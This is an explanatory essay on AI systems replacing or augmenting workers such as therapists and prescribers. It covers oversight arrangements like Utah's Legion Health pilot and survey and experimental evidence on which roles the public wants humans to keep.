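# Keeping humans in valued roles that AI could fill: oversight and safeguards

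## What does it mean to keep a human in a role that AI could fill?

Keeping humans in roles that AI could fill is a problem in AI policy, professional regulation and the economics of work. Software can now do much of the work of therapists, teachers, clinicians, judges, carers and others, so employers, legislators and clients increasingly have to decide whether to keep a person in the role. A safeguard, or guardrail, is any rule, incentive or working arrangement meant to keep a person there, such as a licensing law, a right to a human decision, a review requirement or a union contract. People who argue for safeguards often want quite different things from the human in the role.

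Counselling is a useful first case because the software is already on sale. In July 2025 the startup Slingshot AI released Ash, a chatbot for people who want to talk about stress, relationships and other everyday problems. According to Healthcare Brew's *As AI therapy grows, clinicians try to chart a path forward* (2025), the company had $93 million in funding and trained Ash on what its co-founder called "hundreds of thousands of hours" of clinical conversations. No counsellor takes part when a user talks to Ash. Slingshot's clinicians review users whom the software has flagged as being in crisis or delusional, but users would still get replies if the company let those clinicians go. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, lists Wysa, which has more than six million users in 105 countries, among the apps that people already download and use with no clinical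 oversight.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has described a hypothetical therapy chatbot that involves clinicians less at each stage. In discussion questions for a November 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA (2025) imagined a patient whose doctor has diagnosed major depression and who refuses therapy but will try a chatbot. At first, the doctor prescribes the chatbot and the patient uses it alone at home, without a therapist. In the next version, anyone with a diagnosis can buy it over the counter. Then the chatbot also makes the diagnosis, and it treats the depression with no health care provider involved at any point.

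Ash would augment a counsellor if it wrote up notes for sessions the counsellor ran, because the counsellor would become more capable and keep the role. It replaces a counsellor when it holds the conversations the counsellor used to hold. It can be hard to tell which is happening, and with Ash it depends partly on the user. Ash replaces nobody for a user who could never get an appointment, and Healthcare Brew cites a 2024 survey in which 53% of psychologists had no openings for new patients.

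### Checking, answering and being present

A human counsellor does at least three separable things. She checks the work, noticing when a line of questioning is going badly and changing course. She is accountable for it, because a board can take away her licence and a client can sue her. And she is present, giving the client her live attention in the same room or over video. She does all three in the same hour for the same fee, so until recently there was little reason to distinguish them.

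*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, distinguishes nine roles that a human in an automated system may play, including corrective, resilience, accountability, dignitary and friction roles. Three functions are enough here, because real services can provide one without the others and because they cost very different amounts to supply. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) uses economic terms to separate two of them. It distinguishes "relational presence" labour, whose value lies in the relation between two people, from the work of lawyers, physicians and engineers who command higher fees partly because they are answerable. The paper observes that a therapist supplies both, but that AI affects each differently, because rules that require a licensed human to bear responsibility preserve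 a minimum of the second kind of work. The two functions overlap, since the paper also counts professional accountability among the things that give a practitioner's presence its value. This is plausible, because company from someone who bears no responsibility for you is worth something, but perhaps less.

Clinicians review flagged cases from Ash, but they are not present in the conversation, and none has agreed to answer for what Ash tells a particular user. The terms and conditions, as quoted by Healthcare Brew, say that Ash "is not a healthcare provider or a provider of mental health services". In slides prepared for the FDA's meeting, Slingshot AI says that using the app creates no professional-patient relationship and that the app directs people in crisis to human-led services. These disclaimers may not settle who is liable. Frederic Reamer, an emeritus professor of social work who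 testifies in malpractice cases, told the health news site ClearHealthCosts (2026) that, in his experience, a state that bans AI therapy will look at what such an app does and ignore what its makers call it.

Utah is trying something close to the reverse. Under an agreement with the state, a virtual psychiatric clinic called Legion Health will let its AI renew prescriptions for stable patients on common antidepressants and similar drugs. The state has waived some licensing enforcement to allow this, but the Utah Department of Commerce stresses that patients who are harmed keep every legal remedy they had before. So liability remains even when no clinician has reviewed a renewal, though it may not fall on a person. A company can pay damages, but a person of record, meaning a human named as responsible for the service, also has a licence and a reputation to lose.

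A service can also offer human presence without human oversight of the AI. Pyx, one of the apps that ClearHealthCosts surveys, offers companionship through software, and its makers say "caring staff" are a phone call away for a friendly chat. This gives users a live human voice, which Ash does not have. But callers have no reason to assume that the person who answers has read what the app has been telling them or could correct it.

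### Human oversight, and where the human stands

Most laws and company policies that promise human involvement promise human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, adds two conditions. Oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. It must also be judged by whether harms become rarer or milder, a much stricter test than whether somebody was watching. An overseer needs enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer who has the responsibility without that power provides only an illusion of control.

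Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where AI scans head images for bleeding. An emergency doctor uses the AI's output to decide on treatment, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual decline in the system's accuracy. They sort such work into three layers: a real-time layer, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm; a systemic layer, where developers retrain or redesign the system; and a compliance layer, where officials enforce rules and contracts. All of this work is checking, which the senior radiologist may do superbly without ever meeting a patient.

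The usual shorthand for the overseer's position involves a loop. In the loop, a human approves each decision. On the loop, a human watches and steps in on exceptions. Over the loop, a human sets the goals and reviews overall results. Utah's agreement with Legion, which does not use these terms, moves the physician from the first position to the last on a schedule:

- For the first 250 requests, a licensed physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. This is in the loop. To move on, the AI must agree with the physicians more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements.
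- For the next 1,000, the renewal goes through and the intensive review comes afterwards. The bar rises to above 99%, or at most nine disagreements.
- After that, reviewers look at a random sample each month, and Legion reports rates of agreement, complaints and adverse outcomes to the state. This is over the loop.

The middle stage does not fit "on the loop" well, because a physician who reads the case afterwards cannot stop that renewal. A chatbot from Talkspace, an online therapy company, is a better example. ClearHealthCosts reports that Talkspace launched it this year with blocks intended to let a clinician step in if a conversation "veers too negative".

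Passing a case to a human like this is called escalation, and Legion's system can do it at every stage. The system sends patients to a clinician if they ask for one or show signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. A request is the more reliable trigger, because the others depend on the software recognising the signs.

Agreement with physicians is a sensible measure, but a patient would worry about rare, dangerous errors, and 1,250 cases are too few to show much about how often those occur. Even if none of the cases contained such an error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400 at the usual 95% confidence level. Dangerous errors that did not appear in these cases would have to be found through the monthly samples.

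People use the loop vocabulary loosely. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found at least three everyday meanings: a person whom AI assists, a person to whom AI hands control at key moments, and a person who reviews the finished work. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing paper for its advisory meeting, uses only two categories, a human in the loop or an autonomous system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the metaphor for most decision systems. They argue that it suits remote-controlled robots, where information flows from sensors to an operator and instructions flow back. An AI system that decides on a loan or a diagnosis usually has no such return path, so "in the loop" can mean only that somebody keeps the person informed, as it does in casual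 speech. They call it humanwashing, modelled on greenwashing, when someone uses the phrase to reassure people without saying what the human does. That complaint seems right, but the three positions are still useful as long as whoever uses them also says what the human sees, when, and with what power to change the result.

### Two senses of "scalable"

Once a service grows, someone will say that its oversight has to be scalable. "Scalable" has two meanings that call for different remedies.

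Some work is too large for one person to do, even when each piece of it is within their ability. Talkspace's chief executive has said that the company's records hold 140 million messages. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly 200 working years to read them all once. Any competent clinician could judge any one of those messages, but there are so many that the company has to sample them, have software pick out the worrying ones, or hire more people to read them.

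The other meaning comes from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. There, scalable oversight means supervising work that the overseer could not judge unaided. For example, an AI might propose an odd-looking treatment plan that draws on more studies than any psychiatrist has read, so a psychiatrist cannot tell whether the plan is a mistake or an insight. Hiring more psychiatrists would not help, because none of them could tell either. Researchers instead try to make the judgement easier, for instance by having a second AI criticise the first, by having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, or by breaking the task into pieces small enough for a person to verify.

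A large counselling service could face both problems at once. The likely remedy for each puts more AI between the human and the work, which raises the question of who checks the added AI.

### When the machine can do the job

For a long time nobody needed a theory of why the counsellor or the prescriber was human, because nothing else could do the job. That reason is quickly getting weaker. Early in 2025, Axios described an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, which could book a restaurant table but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that by December 2026 Legion was preparing to start its pilot before the end of the year, and that another company's AI, Doctronic, had been renewing prescriptions in the state since January. Doctronic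 can renew nearly 200 common medicines. In April, Utah's medical board asked the state to halt the Doctronic programme, but officials declined.

Whether AI can provide talking therapy is less settled. According to ClearHealthCosts, Dartmouth researchers reported in 2025 that symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used their chatbot, Therabot. Slingshot's own study of about 300 users of its app, Ash, also found improvement, but it had no control group, so the app may not have caused the improvement. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, says that the FDA has not yet authorised any chatbot for mental health care. It also cites experts who think it is too early to replace a professional with one.

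They may well be right about the chatbots of 2026. But an argument for keeping a human because the software makes mistakes has to be made again for every new model, and it could fail. Under Utah's schedule, for example, a physician checks every renewal only until the AI agrees with physicians often enough. Anyone who wants to keep a human there after that point needs a reason based on accountability or human presence.

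Keeping a person present throughout every conversation takes far more staff than having people review flagged ones. Suppose a service holds 100,000 hours of conversation a week, its software flags 1% of those hours, and a reviewer needs six minutes to read each flagged hour. The reading takes 100 hours a week, which is enough work for four reviewers at 25 hours each. Giving every user a person's attention throughout would take 4,000 counsellors working the same weekly hours.

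Better software could cut the four reviewers to two, or let the same four cover twice the volume, though whether they would still catch much is a separate question. Taking responsibility for cases requires even fewer people, at least on paper, since one clinician can sign for any number of them. The work of the 4,000 counsellors can't be reduced to a comparable degree. AI can take over their notes and scheduling, which frees time for more sessions, but an hour with a counsellor still takes an hour of the counsellor's time. A counsellor can see several clients together, and group therapy is a respectable treatment, but each client then gets only a share of the counsellor's attention.

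## When does AI augment a worker and when does it replace one?

Suppose ten therapists at a clinic hold a total of 250 sessions a week. Each session takes a therapist 80 minutes, with 50 spent with the client and 30 on notes and other paperwork. The clinic buys software that drafts the notes, which halves the paperwork and cuts the time per session to 65 minutes. This looks like a clear case of augmentation, since the therapist still conducts the whole conversation with the client.

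But AI that helps every worker with a task can still remove some of their roles. The clinic's 250 weekly sessions used to take 20,000 minutes of work, or 2,000 minutes for each of its ten therapists. They now take 16,250 minutes, which is the work of 8.1 therapists. If demand stays fixed, the clinic needs almost two fewer therapists. To keep all ten working the same hours, it has to fill about 308 sessions a week, an increase of 23%.

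Whether demand rises that much depends partly on the price. If the clinic cuts its fee in line with the time saved, by about 19%, then 23% more sessions bring in the same revenue as before. So the clinic keeps all ten therapists if clients and insurers spend as much on therapy in total as they did before. That seems likely enough while so many psychologists have no openings for new patients. The job would still change, because each therapist would see about 31 clients a week instead of 25 and spend nearly 26 hours in session, up from 21.

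If demand doesn't rise, the clinic can leave its next two vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing anyone. Employers seem to be doing much the same, and a count of layoffs misses the people they never hired. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it set an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. These companies are all customers of one vendor, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic's own staffing has moved in a similar direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues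 (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that output per person rose as employees adopted AI tools, and that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring.

### Five kinds of technology

A tool can help workers and still be bad for them. To explain why, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sorts technologies into five categories by how they affect the value of human expertise. Most of its examples come from electrical work.

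A labour-augmenting technology makes workers more effective at tasks they already do, as when an electrician swaps a manual wire stripper for an electric one. A capital-augmenting technology improves the machine, such as by making the electric stripper lighter and faster. An automating technology takes over the task, as a robot that installed cable by itself would. A new task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before. Ethernet, fibre optics and occupancy-sensing lighting created new work for electricians, who had to learn to plan, install and maintain them. Finally, an expertise-levelling technology lets less specialised workers do what only specialists could do before. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can measure a patient's blood oxygen in moments. This used to require one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the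 result.

"Labour-augmenting" is narrower than the everyday sense of augmentation because it covers only tasks the worker already does. The categories also overlap, as the economists acknowledge. For example, the clinic's software automates note-writing and is labour-augmenting for the therapist's job as a whole.

In their view, only technology that creates new tasks clearly favours workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", and note that expertise commands a good wage only when somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

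By that standard, an electric wire stripper could help or hurt electricians. They finish more installations in an hour, but if the price of an installation falls faster than output rises, they earn less. A cable-laying robot makes their expertise obsolete and shifts income from workers to the robots' owners. Expertise-levelling technology benefits some workers at the expense of others. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and between 2000 and 2018 the number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60% while their earnings fell relative to the average. New tasks avoid these problems because they create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so there are few incumbents to undercut. By one estimate, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

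New tasks favour workers as a group, but the people who lose their old work may not get the new work. Acemoglu and colleagues report that after 1980, automation in the United States fell disproportionately on production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more formal education. A technology that is good for workers also doesn't necessarily keep a person in any particular role. If AI replaced every therapist and created an equal number of well-paid jobs auditing AI therapy, the labour market might be no worse off, but clients who wanted to talk to a person would be worse off.

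Keeping a person on the job does not guarantee them a substantial role either. The economists imagine two tools for aircraft mechanics. The "Aviation Maintenance Automator" monitors the work through a camera on the technician's hard hat and dictates each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The "AMT Assistant" recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can take on harder repairs with its help. A human does the physical work in both cases, but with the Automator, airlines would have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's training. The technician would only carry out instructions, and the developers hope to have a robot do that instead.

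### Do firms automate too much?

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms automate more often than they should because their incentives are misaligned with overall productivity. An airline might therefore not buy a tool like the AMT Assistant without encouragement, even though it should raise the airline's profits.

Their most interesting argument concerns rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm earns $100. Its specialists take $60, because nobody else can make the product, and its owners take $40. The owners could install a system that does the specialists' work less well. The firm would then earn only $90, but it could run the system with ordinary staff for $40. That would leave the owners $50, which is $10 more than before, even though the firm would produce less. The economists cite evidence that firms do target tasks that pay rents for automation. Managers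 in conflict with a union have a further reason to prefer machines that replace workers, because tools that make workers more essential also give them more bargaining power.

Developers have their own reasons to pursue automation. Leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling it, and many of their staff regard artificial general intelligence, a machine that exceeds all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal. In 2022 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a related danger, which he called the Turing Trap after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. He argued that when developers set out to imitate people, they build substitutes for workers, and that workers who are easy to replace lose the bargaining power they need to claim a share of the gains. Those workers are then badly placed to change course.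 When machines instead do things people can't, people remain indispensable and so keep some power.

The argument's weak point is its claim that firms are making the wrong choice. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence about where investment goes, so such incentives could be real but small.

Joshua Gans, another economist, thinks the exercise is misconceived. He sees a paradox in the definition, because expanding what workers can do tends to make a skill more common, and a skill is valuable partly because it is rare. He compares expertise-levelling technology to education. People who could read and write lost their large advantage once schools taught everyone, but nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which category a technology belongs to. The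 economists suggest that an AI aid that identifies what each pupil is struggling with and suggests lesson plans might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans replies that it might equally let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. He wants economists to start as they did with pollution, by identifying a harm that market prices don't reflect.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, supports Gans's side with a historical example. Cash machines, which were expected to eliminate bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. The post's claim that higher wages will eventually follow if AI raises productivity is less convincing. British wages did eventually rise after the Industrial Revolution, but weavers' earnings fell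 by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, as Acemoglu and colleagues note.

The paradox about scarcity seems to me the lesser of Gans's objections.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe expertise-levelling technology as ambiguous rather than harmful, and they say that technologies outside their definition may still be good for society. Schooling is ambiguous in the same sense, since it lowered the pay of scribes but was still worth it. Acemoglu and colleagues also identify a market failure of the kind Gans asks for, in which owners who automate to capture rents can profit while total output falls.

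Gans's point about prediction is harder to answer, and one of the economists' own comparisons supports it. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners that explains how to remove a stubborn stain and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The economists guess that the two use similar technology and differ in what the employer wants from it. If they are right, no official could tell the two apart by inspecting the software. The economists also cannot say whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

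The best reply is to sort uses instead of technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that work that complements humans is hard to target in the abstract, but they think it is feasible within particular sectors, above all health care and education. A government that pays for schools can ask whether teachers there still choose the lesson, without having to forecast the effects of AI in general. This is more modest than steering a whole technology, which Acemoglu (2026) was still advocating in July in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*. Whether taxes or subsidies could steer a technology is a further question.

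### Which tasks workers would hand over

Sorting uses requires some way to describe how much of a task the human keeps. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, propose a Human Agency Scale with five levels. In a clinic, the levels might look like this:

- **H1:** the AI handles the task entirely by itself, such as sending appointment reminders.
- **H2:** the AI needs a little human input to do its best work. A receptionist glances over an insurance claim before the software files it.
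- **H3:** human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone, perhaps in drafting a treatment plan.
- **H4:** the AI needs substantial human input to finish the task, as when it writes a report from a therapist's own assessment of a client.
- **H5:** the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. It might offer a therapist prompts during a session that she runs.

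Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation. They stress that a higher level is not necessarily better. For example, few people would want appointment reminders to be handled at H5.

They then surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks between January and May 2025. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and feared for their job, they rated how much they would want an AI to do the task completely for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Separately, 52 AI experts judged what AI could already do.

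The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Workers mostly wanted to hand over repetitive or low-value work, and in 69% of the responses that leaned towards automation, they said it would free time for more valuable work. Enthusiasm was usually mild, with only about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more. Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. One worker in this group wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation". Across the survey, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings when describing how they might use AI. Of these workers, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared replacement and 16% mentioned missing human qualities.

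What workers wanted correlated only weakly with what AI could do (0.17). For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary. AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, so that gap has probably widened. Equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations, more than any other option. Tasks that workers placed at H5, the highest level of human involvement, stood out for how much communication with other people they required.

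The survey is a limited guide to who keeps a role. It covers only tasks that people do on a computer, which leaves out most of the work of a carer or a nurse. It also asks about tasks one at a time, so all ten therapists at the clinic could want the software to write their notes without agreeing to be one of the two the clinic no longer needs. Finally, it leaves out the clients, whose wishes may differ from those of the people who serve them.

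### How people use AI now

The most detailed public figures on actual use come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude classifies a large sample of anonymised conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In directive conversations, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and in feedback loops, the user hands over a task and reports back on the results. The other three count as augmentation: the user learns about a subject, works through a task with Claude, or asks Claude to check their own work.

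Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, as augmentation and 45% as automation. Augmentation had led by 56% to 41% in January 2025, but automation had overtaken it by August. The trade site PPC Land gives the augmented share for February 2026 as 53%. By contrast, automation made up about three-quarters of November traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software through its API.

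Anthropic's March 2026 report found that automation on the API had fallen sharply by February. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had come to account for much of the API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. This probably explains the fall, rather than any move by businesses to involve more people. PPC Land also attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

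By the middle of the year, chat conversations were no longer representative of how people worked with Claude. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares products by autonomy, or how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. The report finds more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for almost every kind of output. When people write a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, another Anthropic product, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The same piece of writing can therefore count as augmentation or automation depending on the product used.

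All these figures describe one company's customers. More seriously, they classify how the person typing works with Claude, and that person may not be the worker whose role is at stake. Someone who spends an hour talking through a divorce with a chatbot, asking questions and refining a plan, would probably count as augmented, although a counsellor might once have had that conversation. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves with AI. The executives' conversations may well have been collaborative, but their effect was to replace the analysts.

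### Four questions to ask of a system

To judge whether AI augments or replaces a worker, we can take one task that a particular system does and ask who starts it, who decides the outcome, who meets the person served, and who is accountable for the result. These questions are more informative than labels such as "assistant" and "copilot" or the share of conversations classified as augmentation, which reveal very little. The answers are quite different for the clinic's note-taking software, Legion's prescription renewals and the counselling chatbot Ash.

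| | Clinic's note-taking software | Legion, after its first 1,250 renewals | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The therapist | The patient, by asking for a renewal | The user |
| Who decides? | The therapist, if she reads the draft | The software; reviewers sample cases later | The software |
| Who meets the person served? | The therapist | Nobody, unless the case goes to a clinician | Nobody |
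| Who answers for the result? | The therapist | The company, though perhaps no individual | Unsettled; the company disclaims any professional relationship |

Who starts the work determines whether a professional is involved by default. A therapist who opens the note-taking software can also decide not to use it. When someone uses Ash, no clinician is involved by default, though the software may flag the conversation for one.

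The answers can change even when the software doesn't. If the therapist is tired and signs her notes unread, the software in effect starts deciding what goes into the client's record, though she is still responsible for it. The Aviation Maintenance Automator is another mixed case, in which a person does the physical work and the software makes the decisions. It would be misleading to call either case simply augmentation or replacement, so the separate answers are more useful than a single label.

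The four questions are about a single piece of work, so their answers don't show how many people do it. The answers for the clinic's software would be the same whether the clinic had eight therapists or ten. Anyone who wants to protect the jobs as well as the role also has to ask how many clients each therapist sees and what the clinic does when one leaves.

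## Which roles do people want humans to keep?

Workers have views about which parts of their jobs AI should take over, and so do the people those jobs serve, including clients, patients, pupils and anyone who may one day appear in court. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations to distinguish two reasons for resisting AI. They call resistance performance-based when it stems from the software's shortcomings, as when someone objects to an AI bookkeeper because it makes mistakes. This resistance should fade as the software improves. Better software would not remove principle-based resistance, such as the feeling that a priest has to be a person, however good the sermon.

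Each respondent rated ten randomly chosen occupations, producing 23,570 ratings in total. Respondents read each job's title and description from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should assist the workers, and whether it should take over their core tasks completely. Then they answered again, imagining a more advanced AI that "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost (wording quoted in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar talk by Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026).

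A majority of respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. But 12% of occupations, or about 110, remained off limits because respondents found using AI in them morally repugnant.

To measure repugnance, Friis and Riley used seven statements about whether AI in a job is wrong in itself. One was "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Another said that the respondent would feel betrayed to discover that AI was doing part of the work. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint, and then averaged across everyone who had rated the occupation. An occupation counted as repugnant only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average lay above 4. If the whole interval lay below 4, AI was permissible there, and if it included 4, the public was ambivalent.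 These are some of the scores:

| High scores | | Low scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

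People probably gave high repugnance scores for different reasons. A parent who wants a person to look after a child presumably wants that person's attention and affection. Someone appealing against a benefits decision may care more that the adjudicator is accountable. In athletics, human effort is the point of the contest. A single score can't distinguish these reasons, so it doesn't show whether people would accept a human who only signs off on the AI's work.

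Public support for keeping humans in jobs is also uneven. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay better and to employ disproportionate shares of women and White workers. Protecting only the jobs that the public wants humans to keep would therefore do little for file clerks and switchboard operators.

Friis and Riley conclude that resistance to automation in most occupations is about performance. This slightly overstates their results. Of the 70% of occupations that lacked majority support for automation with current AI, only about two in five gained it when respondents imagined better and cheaper AI. At least 280 occupations still lacked majority support, even though respondents did not clearly find automating them repugnant. Support may have risen in those occupations too, but it did not reach half.

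The results for single occupations are also shaky, because each one had only about 25 raters. Just 13 people favouring automation made a majority, and another 25 raters could easily have gone the other way. The size of the off-limits group also depends on the number of raters. More raters would narrow the confidence intervals, which would move some ambivalent occupations into the repugnant or permissible groups. So 12% is a rough figure, and it is a share of occupations rather than of workers.

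### How the wording changes the answer

Friis and Riley asked about AI taking over a job's core tasks. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans whether AI should play any role at all in various activities, and the answers were much more favourable to AI. Pew's report, by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, found that 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for financial crimes, and 70% thought so for fraud in government benefit claims. Yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* gives fraud examiners as an example of what Friis and Riley call a "moral friction zone", where AI is capable but people still reject it. The likely explanation is that people are happy for software to pick out suspicious claims if an examiner decides what to do about them.

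Mental health shows a similar gap. Therapists are in the off-limits group, but 46% of respondents in Pew's survey accepted at least a small role for AI in providing mental health support. A "small role" could mean anything from drafting a therapist's notes to talking to clients at night, so a company selling either product could cite this figure as support.

Opposition to AI in religious roles changes little with how the question is worded. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% of Americans wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith, and clergy have the highest repugnance score in the table. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reported that 60% also opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to run the country.

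In medicine and justice, people accept AI more readily for some tasks than for others. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents wanted AI to help develop new medicines, and 61% wanted it to help identify suspects in a crime. But CBS News (2026) polled 2,500 adults in March and found Americans less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses than with AI doing impersonal jobs like proofreading. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research showing that patients and the public accept AI more readily for administrative and assistive work in health care than for diagnosing and treating people on its own. In public services, the research found people more comfortable with AI helping to place refugees or get people into work than with AI making parole decisions.

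Teachers make this kind of distinction about their own work. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would give to generative AI. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole thing, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". The researchers conclude that people judge AI task by task. Surveys about whole occupations can't measure this. If a survey found that people want human teachers, we still wouldn't know whether they mind AI marking the homework.

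Eriksson and colleagues studied what makes a use of AI acceptable. They asked 589 Americans to judge 12 uses each, from a set of 100. For each use, participants ticked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. In the version published in 2026, these five perceptions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. All five contributed, so people seem to care about who is accountable as well as whether the AI works. But participants often disagreed about individual uses. Differences between the uses explained only about 37% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise.

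Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Americans may be unusually wary. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. Eriksson and colleagues describe a German study of 71 AI scenarios in which perceived benefits influenced people's overall judgements more than perceived risks did. Neither result shows whether people in other countries would put the same occupations off limits, so it would be unwise to assume that they would.

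### The same message with a different label

Surveys ask people to imagine an AI counsellor, while experiments can give them a supportive message and change only who they think wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports nine such studies with 6,282 participants.

In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but Rubin and colleagues told some participants that another participant was writing it and told the others that an AI was. Those who believed a human wrote the reply rated it as more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, a modest difference. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with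 50% if the label had no effect.

The result seems reliable. Zhao (2025), a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with a different AI model and 272 participants and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47 standard deviations. Participants rated the replies highly in both cases, giving an average of 9.2 out of 10 when they thought a human wrote them and 8.5 when they thought an AI did.

The label mattered more for some kinds of empathy than for others. When Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that showed understanding of the person's feelings, the ratings were almost the same under either label. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the ratings differed when the replies expressed shared feeling or a wish to help. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them but not that it cares.

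The human label helped less when participants suspected that the person had used AI to write the reply. They found such replies less empathic and less supportive, though Zhao's smaller study found no significant effect of suspicion. If the original finding holds, counsellors who use AI to answer messages could lose some of what clients value in a human reply, even if the wording improves.

Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a human reply after a wait, which varied in length. Many chose to wait. They expected a human to understand them better, care more and make them less lonely, while those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some participants even chose to wait for a human who would read what they had written but not reply. A silent reader gives no advice and corrects no mistakes, so these participants seem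 to have wanted human presence for its own sake.

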